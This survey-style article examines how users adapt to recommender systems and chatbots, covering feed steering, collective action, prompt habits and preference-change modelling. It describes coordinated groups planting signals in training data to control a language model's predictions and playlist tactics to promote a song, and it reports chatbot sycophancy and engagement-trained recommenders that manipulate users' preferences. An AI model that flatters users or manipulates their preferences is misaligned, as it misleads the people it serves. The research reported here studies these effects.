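This helps to explain why Haupt and colleagues are more pessimistic than Cen and colleagues about strategic behavior when interests are aligned. The horror fan plays alone against a platform whose user models are fixed, so he can't make things worse for other horror fans. He also ignores any enjoyment he loses while the platform is learning, and that loss is the main harm to Haupt's minority users.

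The benefits of personalization may not justify the distortion it causes. If the platform recommended mainstream videos to everyone, users would have no reason to distort their behavior. Minority users would still like 90 percent of their recommendations, and majority users would like 90 percent instead of 100.

### What TikTok users say they do

Haupt and colleagues also surveyed TikTok users in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and analyzed 100 complete responses. Nearly 60 percent said they did something to curate their feeds. About 21 percent made sure to watch the kinds of content they wanted more of, and 17 percent used likes, follows and similar signals.

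Some respondents described behavior like that in the model. One person watched videos in the "correct" categories to the end even when they were uninteresting, and skipped everything in the "wrong" ones. Another pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy, without enjoying them, when the feed got too dark. A third had a strong interest in religion but kept it from TikTok because the app seemed too frivolous.

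The researchers asked whether people would behave differently in a private mode that didn't affect their recommendations. About 30 percent said they would. Ten people said they would watch things they currently avoided being associated with, such as embarrassing videos. Nine would watch videos they liked but didn't want filling their feeds, and another nine would explore more. The first group may care more about privacy than about recommendations, so the clearest evidence that people avoid content they like because of how it affects their recommendations comes from only the nine people in the second group.

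Participants also said which videos they would watch to change their feeds in a particular way. Most chose American football or weightlifting to see less make-up content, and beard-cutting or weight loss to see more sports. More than half of the explanations relied on which content is traditionally for men or women. This supports the idea that users send signals by acting out stereotypes, although the questions were hypothetical.

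The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, and all the data is self-reported. Their answers are good evidence that many people think about steering their feeds, but not of how much of their viewing this affects.

### Why coordinated changes don't average out

One user can change her own feed but has almost no effect on a model trained on data from millions of people. Unrelated changes in many users' behavior also tend to cancel out.

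*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies people who act together to influence a model. The group makes up a fraction α of the people in a company's training data. Its members agree on a signal, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and pair it with a label they want, such as "software developer". They succeed if the trained model gives that label to other résumés containing the signal.

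Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate their main theorem. If the company learns perfectly from its data, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) · r · Δ

where r is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data. Δ measures how far the label the group wants falls behind the most likely label when the signal appears there, and is at most 1.

If one in 10,000 ordinary résumés contains the signal and Δ is 1, a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 90 percent. If one in 100 did, the group would need about 9 percent of the data for the same guarantee.

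A small group can succeed because the model's prediction for a résumé with the unusual character depends on the other résumés that contain it, not on the whole dataset. In the first case, group members outnumber everyone else with the character by about ten to one. Collecting more résumés wouldn't dilute the effect if the new ones contained the same mix of members and non-members.

Hardt and colleagues tested this by training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict IT freelancers' skills from their résumés. The group inserted a rare dash every 20 words in its résumés and changed their labels. It controlled the prediction almost every time with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés (0.5 percent). More thorough training made the model easier to steer, because the model learned the group's pattern better.

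Members who couldn't change the labels had a harder time. They had to insert the dash in about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the label they wanted, which was 1 to 5 percent of the whole dataset. Even then, they could get the label among the predicted skills but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction. Users of a recommender system have more control, because their clicks and ratings are often the labels.

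A group's success depends on how well its members coordinate as well as on its size. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members making mistakes, such as using the wrong character. In some cases, these mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100 percent to under 60 percent. A group with 0.25 percent of the data and a 10 percent error rate did better than a group twice as large with a 40 percent error rate.

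Users might also coordinate without meaning to. If a million users come to believe from a news story that comments matter more than likes, their behavior will shift in the same direction, and the changes won't cancel out. A shared folk theory could therefore distort a platform's data more than a larger number of theories held by individual users.

### Fans and playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans trying to promote a new song on a music platform by each adding it to one playlist. The researchers then took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used, trained it on a public set of Spotify playlists, and counted how often it recommended the song to other people.

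Adding the song at the same position in every playlist achieved little. A recommender shows only its top few songs, so a song that ranks just below them in many contexts may never appear. The fans did much better when they targeted particular contexts. One tactic was to put the song just before a popular song, so that many fans targeted similar contexts. Another was to put it right after a rare song. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so a single playlist could supply much of the evidence about what should follow such a song.

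With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the training data. This was about 40 times the share of recommendations that an average song with the same number of appearances got. The fans didn't need to know how the model worked internally, but they had to share information about which songs were popular or rare.

### Helping other people's recommendations

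Joining a group like this takes effort, and people who stay out may benefit anyway. According to Hardt and colleagues, joining is in a person's interest if S − c > γS, or S > c/(1 − γ), where S is the group's success rate, c is the effort of taking part, and γ is the share of the benefit that outsiders get. If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, everyone has a selfish reason to join when the group succeeds more than 40 percent of the time, and nobody does below that rate.

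Some users try to influence recommendations for unselfish reasons. TikTok users, for example, have organized campaigns to interact with posts by creators they think the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

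Fedorova and colleagues model a platform that arranges ratings in a table of users and items and keeps only the strongest patterns. If a small group's pattern is too weak, the platform drops it and recommends popular items to the group instead. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. If a group of readers all give the same rating to one niche book and rate nothing else, the strength of their pattern is the rating times the square root of the number of readers. For example, nine readers who rate the book 4 form a pattern of strength 4 × √9 = 12.

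If the platform drops patterns weaker than 20, these readers get popular books they don't want. If 30 mainstream readers with no interest in the niche book also rate it 3, the pattern's strength can rise to as much as √(9 × 4² + 30 × 3²) ≈ 20.3, which might be enough for the platform to keep it. The increase is smaller if the pattern overlaps with the mainstream readers' real tastes. The mainstream readers also have to rate the niche book below their own favorites, or the platform may start recommending it to them.

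Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this gives the niche readers what they want without making anyone else's recommendations worse. The platform also gains, whether its goal is accurate recommendations or engagement. The gain in engagement follows almost directly from their definition of engagement, which includes the insincere ratings.

They also ran a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a language model to pick two books for each user from a list of four. They then had 80 percent of the users who liked popular books add one of ten niche books to their shelves, and retrained the model. Before the retraining, the model recommended the niche books to between 7 and 58 percent of the test users who had actually shelved them. Afterwards, the figure was at least 90 percent for every book, and overall accuracy hardly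 changed.

The simulated campaign was far larger than a real one is likely to be. Only 10 to 26 test users had shelved each book. The test also couldn't show whether the model had learned who likes the niche books or just recommended them to everybody, because the wrong answers on each list came from the 100 most popular authors. A model that always picked the niche book would have passed.

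## How people adapt to chatbots

A recommender gives its users a few ways to respond, such as clicking, skipping and rating, but people talk to a chatbot like ChatGPT in their own words. The text a user types, called a *prompt*, can be one word or a page of instructions. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write, which has to infer from the prompt what the user wants.

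A chatbot's reply shows the user how well a prompt worked. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. One student had listed the ingredients at home and asked for a recipe that used only those, but the chatbot suggested extra groceries three times in a row. The student started writing more precise prompts, and this became a habit. TikTok users who swipe past wedding videos never get feedback this fast or this clear. But companies keep updating their chatbots' models, so a wording that works today may not work in six months.

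People choose their words to help a chatbot understand them, but also to control what it infers about them. Suppose a woman wants an opinion on a short story she has written. She can ask which scenes drag, which gives the chatbot better information about what she wants. She might also say that a friend wrote the story, because she expects flattery otherwise. This hides her stake in the story and gives the chatbot worse information about who she is.

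### How much users contribute to an upgrade

When a better model comes out, people change how they write prompts, and part of the improvement in results comes from that change. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this by randomly giving 1,893 people one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Each person had ten tries at describing a picture well enough for the generator to reproduce it, and the best fifth earned an extra $8.

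People using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. They scored 0.0164 higher on average on a computed measure of similarity, about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts people had written with DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. The scores rose by 0.0084, so the model alone accounted for 51 percent of the gain, and the prompts people wrote with DALL-E 3 accounted for the other 49 percent.

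People using the newer model wrote prompts 24 percent longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap grew with each try. The extra words were as descriptive as the rest. When the researchers ran these longer prompts through DALL-E 2, the results were no better than those from the shorter prompts. The extra detail helped only with the newer model, and people had discovered this just by looking at the pictures.

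The even split is a rough estimate, because the true effect of the changed prompts (p = 0.024) could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015.

These people wrote more because it got them a better picture right away, as naive users would. They weren't being strategic, since the instructions explained that the generator kept no memory between prompts, so what they typed couldn't affect later pictures. The exogeneity assumption holds for naive users of a recommender, but it can fail for naive users of a chatbot or an image generator because the best way to ask depends on the system.

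Another group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before the image generator receives it. The rewriting eliminated 58 percent of the gain from the upgrade. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which is harmful when the goal is an exact copy. The participants didn't know about the rewriting, so some may have changed their own wording to try to fix mistakes that GPT-4 had introduced.

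### Saying less to a better model

ChatGPT's users, by contrast, seem to have started explaining less. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share publicly. For each prompt that asked for a task, they recorded whether it named the action. "Translate the text below" names it, while "here is the song" leaves ChatGPT to infer that the user wants a translation.

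The share of these prompts that named the action fell from 62.9 percent in 2023 to 48.0 percent in 2025, the largest change in the study. The share of requests with polite words like "please" and "thank you" also fell, from 16.2 to 10.9 percent. Among indirect requests, the share that were just fragments or pasted text without any instruction rose from 24 to 40 percent.

Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. Someone who would have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 can now type "to English".

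The larger share of follow-up messages in the 2025 sample explains very little of the decline. Follow-ups such as "continue" often leave the action unstated, but if people had worded opening prompts and follow-ups as they did in 2023, the larger share of follow-ups would have lowered the overall figure by less than one point. Among opening prompts alone, the share that named the action fell by 12.2 points.

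It can make sense to write more to a better image generator and less to a better chatbot. Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of a result with the formula

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort she puts into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs k, the effort that maximizes Q − kx is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Suppose s = 1 and k = 0.1. If the model's capability rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the best effort rises from 2.7 to 3.7, because the model can now use the extra detail. If capability rises to 1, the best effort falls to 2.3, because a short prompt is enough.

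Jahani and colleagues write that people put in more effort when a model is more capable. By their formula, this is true only until the result reaches about 63 percent of perfect quality, after which a better model lets people write less. Their participants had to copy a picture exactly, which is hard, so they may have been below that point. People who ask ChatGPT for a translation are probably well above it.

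### New habits or new users?

The fall of 14.9 points might not be due to learning. People tend to share chats they find successful or entertaining. If they showed off elaborate prompts in 2023, when ChatGPT was a novelty, and shared more ordinary chats in 2025, the share of explicit requests would fall even if nobody had changed how they write. ChatGPT also gained many users in those two years, and the newcomers may have been terse from the start. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge both problems and say their data can't separate adaptation from a change in who uses ChatGPT.

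*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analyzed the conversations of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Users as a group moved toward more complex tasks, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Simple factual questions, for example, fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations. Individuals changed much less. Their sentences got 6 to 10 percent longer and their success rate rose by at most 2 percent, while the matching changes in the whole population were about three times as large.

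Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure whether people named the action they wanted, and six months is short compared with two years. Still, it could easily be wrong to conclude from a trend in chat logs that people are learning.

Individual habits seem to form early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of WildChat, a project that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their chat logs. Users settled into ways of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations, and phrases they used early on were 5 to 50 times more likely to come up again. When they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting again. This fits the idea that a new model prompts people to adapt, but users chose when to switch, and may have done so when they already felt like experimenting.

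Experienced users also get better results. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used its chatbot Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, their success rate was about 4 percentage points higher after adjusting for the type of task, the model and the country. Claude itself judged what counted as a success. Anthropic attributes the difference to habits and strategies people develop with practice. But Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who became heavy Copilot users were already different in their early conversations. If the same is true of Claude users, part of the difference may come from who keeps using Claude rather than from practice.

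People who take a technical interest in prompts may also be changing in the opposite direction from other users. Šekrst and Karlić found the reverse of their main results in a preliminary sample from Reddit forums about writing prompts. An average over all users could hide two groups that are becoming less alike.

### Conflicting rules for writing prompts

Like users of social media feeds, chatbot users have folk theories, which they use to decide how to write prompts. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot in Microsoft's web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Almost all had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies often contradicted each other.

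Some students wrote as much as they could because they believed a detailed prompt gets a detailed answer. Others split the task into several short prompts because they believed Copilot misses details in long ones. Others wrote as they would to a person because they thought Copilot responded like one. They had picked up these rules through trial and error, from friends and on social media. None of them mentioned using the company's own advice.

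When Copilot didn't give them what they wanted, the students often blamed their own wording. This makes their theories about prompting hard to disprove, because a student who thinks detailed prompts work better and gets a bad answer concludes that the prompt wasn't detailed enough.

Trial and error is also less reliable than it seems, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. For this reason, Jahani and colleagues had to generate ten images from every prompt and average the scores. Someone who rewords a question once and gets a better answer can't tell whether the new wording helped or whether repeating the original question would also have produced a better answer. Many of the students believed that the same question would always get the same answer unless Copilot's sources changed, so they had no reason to attribute a better answer to chance.

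The company can also change the chatbot's behavior without telling anyone. Most chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of developer instructions that overrides what the user types. Users usually can't see it. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) describe how xAI edited the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times within one week in July 2025. They warn that users may attribute behavior to the model when it comes from these instructions. Similarly, a user who tried a new wording that week might have credited it with a change that the edits caused.

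People also bring habits from older tools. *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) asked 450 people how often they used ChatGPT, search engines and voice assistants such as Alexa, then had them use ChatGPT to help with a decision, such as which of three diets is healthiest. People who used search engines every day took about 14 seconds to write a typical prompt, compared with 7 seconds for those who rarely searched, and their prompts were more than twice as long. Frequent users of voice assistants wrote prompts that were more like commands, with few filler words and little hedging.

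Liu and colleagues also report that frequent search engine users tended to make small edits to their last prompt, as they might with a search query, while frequent ChatGPT users tried more varied wordings. The evidence about ChatGPT users is stronger. When the researchers averaged over whole sessions, the similarity between a person's prompts didn't differ significantly with how often they used search engines.

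Experience with older tools was also weakly related to what people expected of ChatGPT. For example, frequent searchers were less likely to expect it to be good at summarizing, but the correlation was only about −0.1, which accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation. The study cannot show that older tools caused any of these habits, since people who search every day may differ from others in many ways. Participants did adapt during the session, and tended to write a more detailed prompt after a reply fell short of their expectations.

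One result does not fit well with the theory that people become terse and blunt as they get used to chatbots. The frequent ChatGPT users wrote shorter prompts than people who rarely or never used it, but they were also more polite and used fewer words that depend on context, like "this" and "here". If familiarity had caused the changes that Šekrst and Karlić found, frequent users would more likely have been less polite and used more of these words. This makes it a little more plausible that newcomers caused the changes.

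### Avoiding flattery

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise their ideas, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *SWAY* (2026) measured this in six models by wording questions to lean toward or away from a position. The models generally agreed more with the position when the wording leaned toward it. A user who wants an honest answer therefore has a reason to hide what she hopes to hear.

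Some users word their questions to avoid hinting at the answer they expect. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum for discussions of flattery and related subjects in the second half of 2025, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. One user advised against mentioning that you felt unwell after eating a banana when asking whether bananas are an allergen, because ChatGPT would then lean toward saying yes. The user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead.

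The drawback of this tactic is that the neutral question leaves out the symptom, which is the most useful fact for working out whether the person has an allergy. The user gets a more balanced answer to a less relevant question. A viewer who skips a cat video she would enjoy makes a similar tradeoff.

Other people gave ChatGPT standing instructions to challenge their reasoning, switched to another chatbot, or learned to skim past the compliments. Some pretended to be somebody else to see whether ChatGPT would go along with whatever they told it.

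About 8 percent of the discussions concerned prompts or instructions for reducing flattery. This is a rough estimate based on word lists, and the discussions were selected by searching for the topic, so the share of all ChatGPT users who use such prompts or instructions could be far lower. About 10 percent of the discussions were positive about the flattery or related behavior. Some people said it had helped them through a mental health crisis, and they would have no reason to word their questions neutrally.

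Many others may not notice the flattery. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants easily spotted some kinds of manipulation, such as a chatbot claiming authority it didn't have, but often missed flattery and politeness or thought they were normal.

How much neutral wording helps also depends on the model. On moral questions, *SWAY* found that a Mistral model was the most easily swayed and Claude Sonnet the least. Claude Haiku's answers leaned against the user's view on some contested topics when the question was strongly worded. Someone who learned to hide her opinions from one chatbot might keep doing so with another whose answers they wouldn't affect, and so withhold useful context without any benefit.

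### What people think a chatbot remembers

Hiding an opinion in one question doesn't help much if the chatbot has saved it from an earlier conversation. ChatGPT and Copilot can store facts about a user and use them later. These notes are a user model written in ordinary language. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's stored memories, gives the example of a note that the user has "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". A film recommender's model might also reflect someone's anxieties, but as numbers the user couldn't interpret.

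People have different ideas about how a chatbot's memory works. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some thought that a chatbot remembers only the current conversation. Others thought that its memory is an extension of its training data, or that it actively processes what it is told. Many said they didn't know how it works.

These beliefs affect what people do. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation may open a new chat to stop a chatbot from following a bad instruction. If the chatbot has saved the instruction, the new chat may have the same problem. The same person may also tell the chatbot things she would keep to herself if she knew it was saving them.

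Other users overestimate what chatbots remember. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who asked a chatbot to redo work from an earlier conversation it couldn't access. Some users instead pasted in parts of the old transcript, which suggests they didn't expect it to remember.

Some people want to edit what a chatbot remembers about them. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up their own chatbots for emotional support, six participants wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that they wouldn't have to revisit it. One wanted to keep everything. Another wanted to block some memories for a while and bring them back later, because people change. If a chatbot allowed all this, its model of a user would depend partly on what the user chose to show it. Someone who deleted the conversations from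 her worst weeks would look more cheerful than she is, and the chatbot might miss signs that she was having another bad week.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that asking ChatGPT to forget a fact doesn't remove it. Deleting the message that contained the fact may not be enough either, because later replies can depend on the fact. For example, if a user mentions her address, asks for a good restaurant, and then deletes the message with her address, the chatbot's list of nearby restaurants still reveals roughly where she lives.

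The surest way to keep information from a chatbot is never to type it. Of the 36 graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed, 35 limited how they used chatbots. But these limits ranged from withholding personal data to refusing to use a chatbot for important writing, and only 10 of the students raised privacy as a concern. Most of them may have been protecting their skills and work more than their data.

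Users who withhold information also make it harder for a chatbot to understand them. When the interviewer asked about privacy, one student in the Copilot study realized that a request for halal restaurants had revealed their religion. The student couldn't have gotten the right restaurants without revealing it. They contrasted Copilot with TikTok, which learns what people like from what they watch. With Copilot, the student said, "you have to plug in the information". Seymour and colleagues noticed that participants typed in a lot about themselves very quickly, and suspect that they didn't always do so consciously.

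### Simulated users

Developers often test chatbots on language models that simulate users. This is cheaper than recruiting people, and old chat logs are an obvious source of examples for the models to imitate.

The WildChat logs may come from unusual users. Researchers have used WildChat to train models and build tests, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resemble Copilot's most active users far more than its typical ones. By the end of the periods they compared, 55 percent of WildChat conversations asked for a piece of text, compared with 12 percent on Copilot. WildChat also contains many near-identical prompts that appear to come from automated programs.

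Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), only 1.0 percent of messages from simulated customers based on GPT-4o were short, compared with 15.3 percent of messages from people. UserLM-8b, another simulator, gave 4.8 pieces of identifying information, such as ID numbers, per message, while people gave 2.6. Real customers got angry and called things ridiculous, while the simulated ones politely tried another approach. A chatbot that does well with these patient, well-organized customers may do much worse with real ones.

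The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behavior and that of real users. The simulators omitted some common behaviors and produced others that real users didn't show. Pairing simulators that had complementary strengths narrowed the gap somewhat.

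Imitating users more accurately won't be enough if the chatbot itself changes. In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, replaying a perfect record of people's DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 would have predicted an improvement of 0.0084, but the improvement with real users was 0.0164. The forecast would have missed about half the gain because people wrote longer prompts once they saw what the new model could do.

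A simulated user that reads the chatbot's replies could adjust its prompts too, but it has learned how to adjust from people who were using the old model. Developers could test how well this carries over by training a simulator only on chats from before an upgrade, letting it talk to the upgraded model, and comparing its prompts with those that real users wrote in the following weeks. They would need to follow the same users before and after the upgrade, or they might mistake the arrival of new users for adaptation.

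## Why a fixed model of preference change fails

A recommender can change what people like, and a company might want to know about such changes before releasing a new one. Carroll and colleagues proposed training simulated users on old logs and observing how their preferences change when the new recommender picks what they see.

A recommender trained to keep people engaged over a long period may have an incentive to manipulate them. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so the recommender can increase engagement by moving people toward those tastes.

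### How the forecast works

The method uses two conditional probabilities. One is the choice model,

P(xₜ | sₜ, uₜ)

which is the probability that a user picks item xₜ from the list on offer, sₜ, given current preferences uₜ. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the conditional logit. The other describes the preference dynamics,

P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ)

where z is the user's internal state. This includes preferences and anything else that affects the user's behavior in the long run.

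Nobody knows the preference dynamics of real people, so a neural network has to learn them from the logs. The network takes the lists and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices people made. The logs don't record preferences, so the network can only infer the ones that best explain the choices, assuming the choice model is right.

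The forecast for a new policy then repeats four steps:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from the record so far.
2. The new policy picks a list of items.
3. The choice model picks an item from the list, using the estimated preferences.
4. The program adds the list and the choice to the record.

Averaging many of these runs gives a forecast of how preferences would change under the new policy.

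The company also has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining this directly. They instead name some safe shifts, which are changes they consider fairly unlikely to be a problem, and penalize a policy for departing from them. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if a recommender showed people random items. The size of a departure is

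D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user picked under the new policy, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what the user's preferences would have been under the safe shift. Suppose a user comes to value conspiracy videos at 0.9 each, but would have valued them at 0.2 if the recommender had been random. Every conspiracy video the user picks then adds 0.7 to the penalty.

### Results with simulated people

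Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people so they could compare its estimates with true preferences. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. People were easier to satisfy when their preferences were near 270 degrees, because they chose most consistently there. The network learned from 7,500 records of ten choices each.

The table shows scores for two recommenders trained directly on the simulated people. Both used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at a high total score over time. The columns show the value of the same chosen items under the preferences people ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have had with random recommendations.

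| | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Trained with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained only for engagement pushed people into one small region of the circle, where they liked what they got but would have found it worthless before their preferences changed. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat. A recommender trained with the penalty on the learned model, without access to the simulated people, did nearly as well, with a true total of 15.52.

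Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with incorrect values of β, the choice model's measure of how consistently people choose. It still estimated preferences almost as well as an ideal observer who knew the true dynamics. Larger errors in β made the estimates worse, but they also made the method worse at predicting choices, so a designer could tell that something was wrong.

This is reassuring only about errors in β. The simulated people still chose according to their preferences and the items on the list, so the formula was right and only its numbers were wrong. The result doesn't extend to a person who holds back a click to influence the feed, because that person's choices follow a different formula.

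### The missing belief

Neither probability has a term for what the user believes about the policy. The simulated users expected to see more of whatever was most common in the current list, but they did not know that their own choices affected what came next.

Let bₜ be the user's belief about how the policy responds to clicks. The two probabilities become

P(xₜ | sₜ, uₜ, bₜ)

P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ, bₜ)

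Whether strategic users believe they can steer their feeds affects what they choose, and it can also affect how their preferences change. The simulated people adjusted their tastes to suit the content they expected, and someone who thinks she can steer her feed will expect different content from someone who doesn't.

Reading z as everything that affects long-term behavior, including beliefs, would fix the formula for preference dynamics, as long as beliefs change only because of what the feed shows and not because of, say, a news story. It wouldn't fix the choice model, which depends only on preferences and the list.

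Leaving users' belief about the policy out of the model may do no visible harm as long as the policy stays the same. Suppose users have settled on a belief b_old about a policy that has run for years. Every choice in the log then comes from P(x | s, u, b_old), and since b_old never varies, the data look just like data from a formula without it. A model that omits the belief can therefore predict tomorrow's clicks very well, just as the models that Lucas criticized could forecast well while policy stayed the same.

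When the policy changes and users' belief becomes b_new, step 2 of the forecast is still correct because the company knows its new policy. But step 3 is wrong, because it generates the choices people would have made under their old belief. Step 4 then adds a wrong choice to the record, step 1 infers wrong preferences from that record, and the policy uses those preferences to pick the next list. If people were already steering the old policy, step 1 was wrong from the start.

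### A false alarm and a missed shift

Suppose a man enjoys 60 percent of the cooking videos an app shows him and clicks on every one he enjoys. His click rate is his liking times his willingness to click:

click rate = liking × willingness

The app's choice model assumes that willingness is always 1, so it treats the click rate as a measure of liking. The table shows two possible outcomes after the app changes its policy.

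| | Liking | Willingness | Click rate | Model's estimate of liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False alarm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Missed shift | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the false alarm, he likes cooking videos as much as ever but has noticed that each click now brings many more of them, so he skips half the ones he would otherwise click. The model's estimate of his liking falls by half. The company might then abandon a policy that hasn't changed anyone's tastes, or stop showing cooking videos to someone who enjoys them.

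In the missed shift case, the new policy has made the user much fonder of cooking videos, but he has also become more careful and clicks on only two thirds of the ones he likes. His click rate hasn't changed, so the estimated shift and the penalty are both zero. Missing the shift is harmless for cooking videos, but the penalty is supposed to catch this kind of change when the videos are about gambling.

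Clicks can even move in the opposite direction from preferences. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who limit their clicks to protect their own opinions. An opinion is a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favor). If a person clicks on an article with position a, the new opinion is

α × original opinion + β × last opinion + (1 − α − β) × a

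where β is now the weight on the last opinion. If the person doesn't click, the opinion drifts back toward where it started.

Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and someone firmly against a new law (−1) keeps getting articles in favor of it (1). If she clicks on all of them, her opinion moves to 0 after one article and eventually settles at 0.25, slightly in favor. But under one of the strategies in the model, she would click less whenever her opinion had drifted too far from its starting point. She would then be clicking less because the articles were persuading her. Under a standard choice model, the same drop in clicks would mean that she agreed with them less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh studied this only mathematically and in simulations, so it isn't clear how many people behave this way.

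The random recommender that Carroll and colleagues use as a baseline has a related problem, because people who know that a feed is random have no reason to withhold clicks. The man in the false alarm example would click on 60 percent of cooking videos in a random feed and 30 percent in the personalized one. A company comparing logs from both would conclude that personalization had halved his liking for cooking, when he clicks less only because his clicks in the personalized feed affect what he is shown later.

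### One equation, two unknowns

A click rate of 0.3 could mean a liking of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.5, or a liking of 0.3 and a willingness of 1. With more data of the same kind, the company would know the click rate more precisely but still not know how to split it into these two factors. It could conclude only that liking is at least 0.3, and even that could be wrong if people sometimes click on things they don't enjoy.

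Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that different estimates of a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices, so the correct one may be impossible to determine. In their experiments, restricting the estimates to a certain family of smooth curves was enough to get good answers. They assume a choice model because learning it from the same data as the preference dynamics seemed too difficult.

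Economists call this the *identification problem*, and it applies to much more than clicks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring what people want from the choices they make over time. These methods have to estimate how much a person values each action in each situation, what the person expects each action to lead to, and how much the person cares about the future. With ten situations and two actions in each, Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers, while complete knowledge of the person's behavior supplies only ten known ones.

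A model can explain any person's behavior perfectly by setting the value of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. With these values, every situation is equally good to end up in, so the person has no reason to plan ahead. So for any strategic user, there is a naive user with different tastes who would behave exactly the same way under the current policy.

Two viewers who behave the same way under one policy may behave differently when it changes. In the earlier example, a strategic viewer skips a cat video worth 1 to her because a click would reduce the value of the next ten videos from 20 to 10. A naive viewer who dislikes cats would skip it too. If the app stops responding to clicks, clicking is worth 21 to the strategic viewer and skipping is worth 20, so she clicks. The naive viewer still skips. Rawat and Rust make the general point that explanations which fit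 the old data equally well can predict different behavior in a new environment.

The warning sign that Carroll and colleagues found for wrong values of β may also be absent here. A model that treats caution as dislike can predict choices under the old policy perfectly, so testing it on more data from that policy would not reveal the error.

### What other data could help

To separate liking from willingness, a company needs something that affects one but not the other. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) uses this idea to measure how much people care about the future. The method relies on variation that changes what people can expect later but not what they get now. If people choose differently in response to that variation, the future must matter to them.

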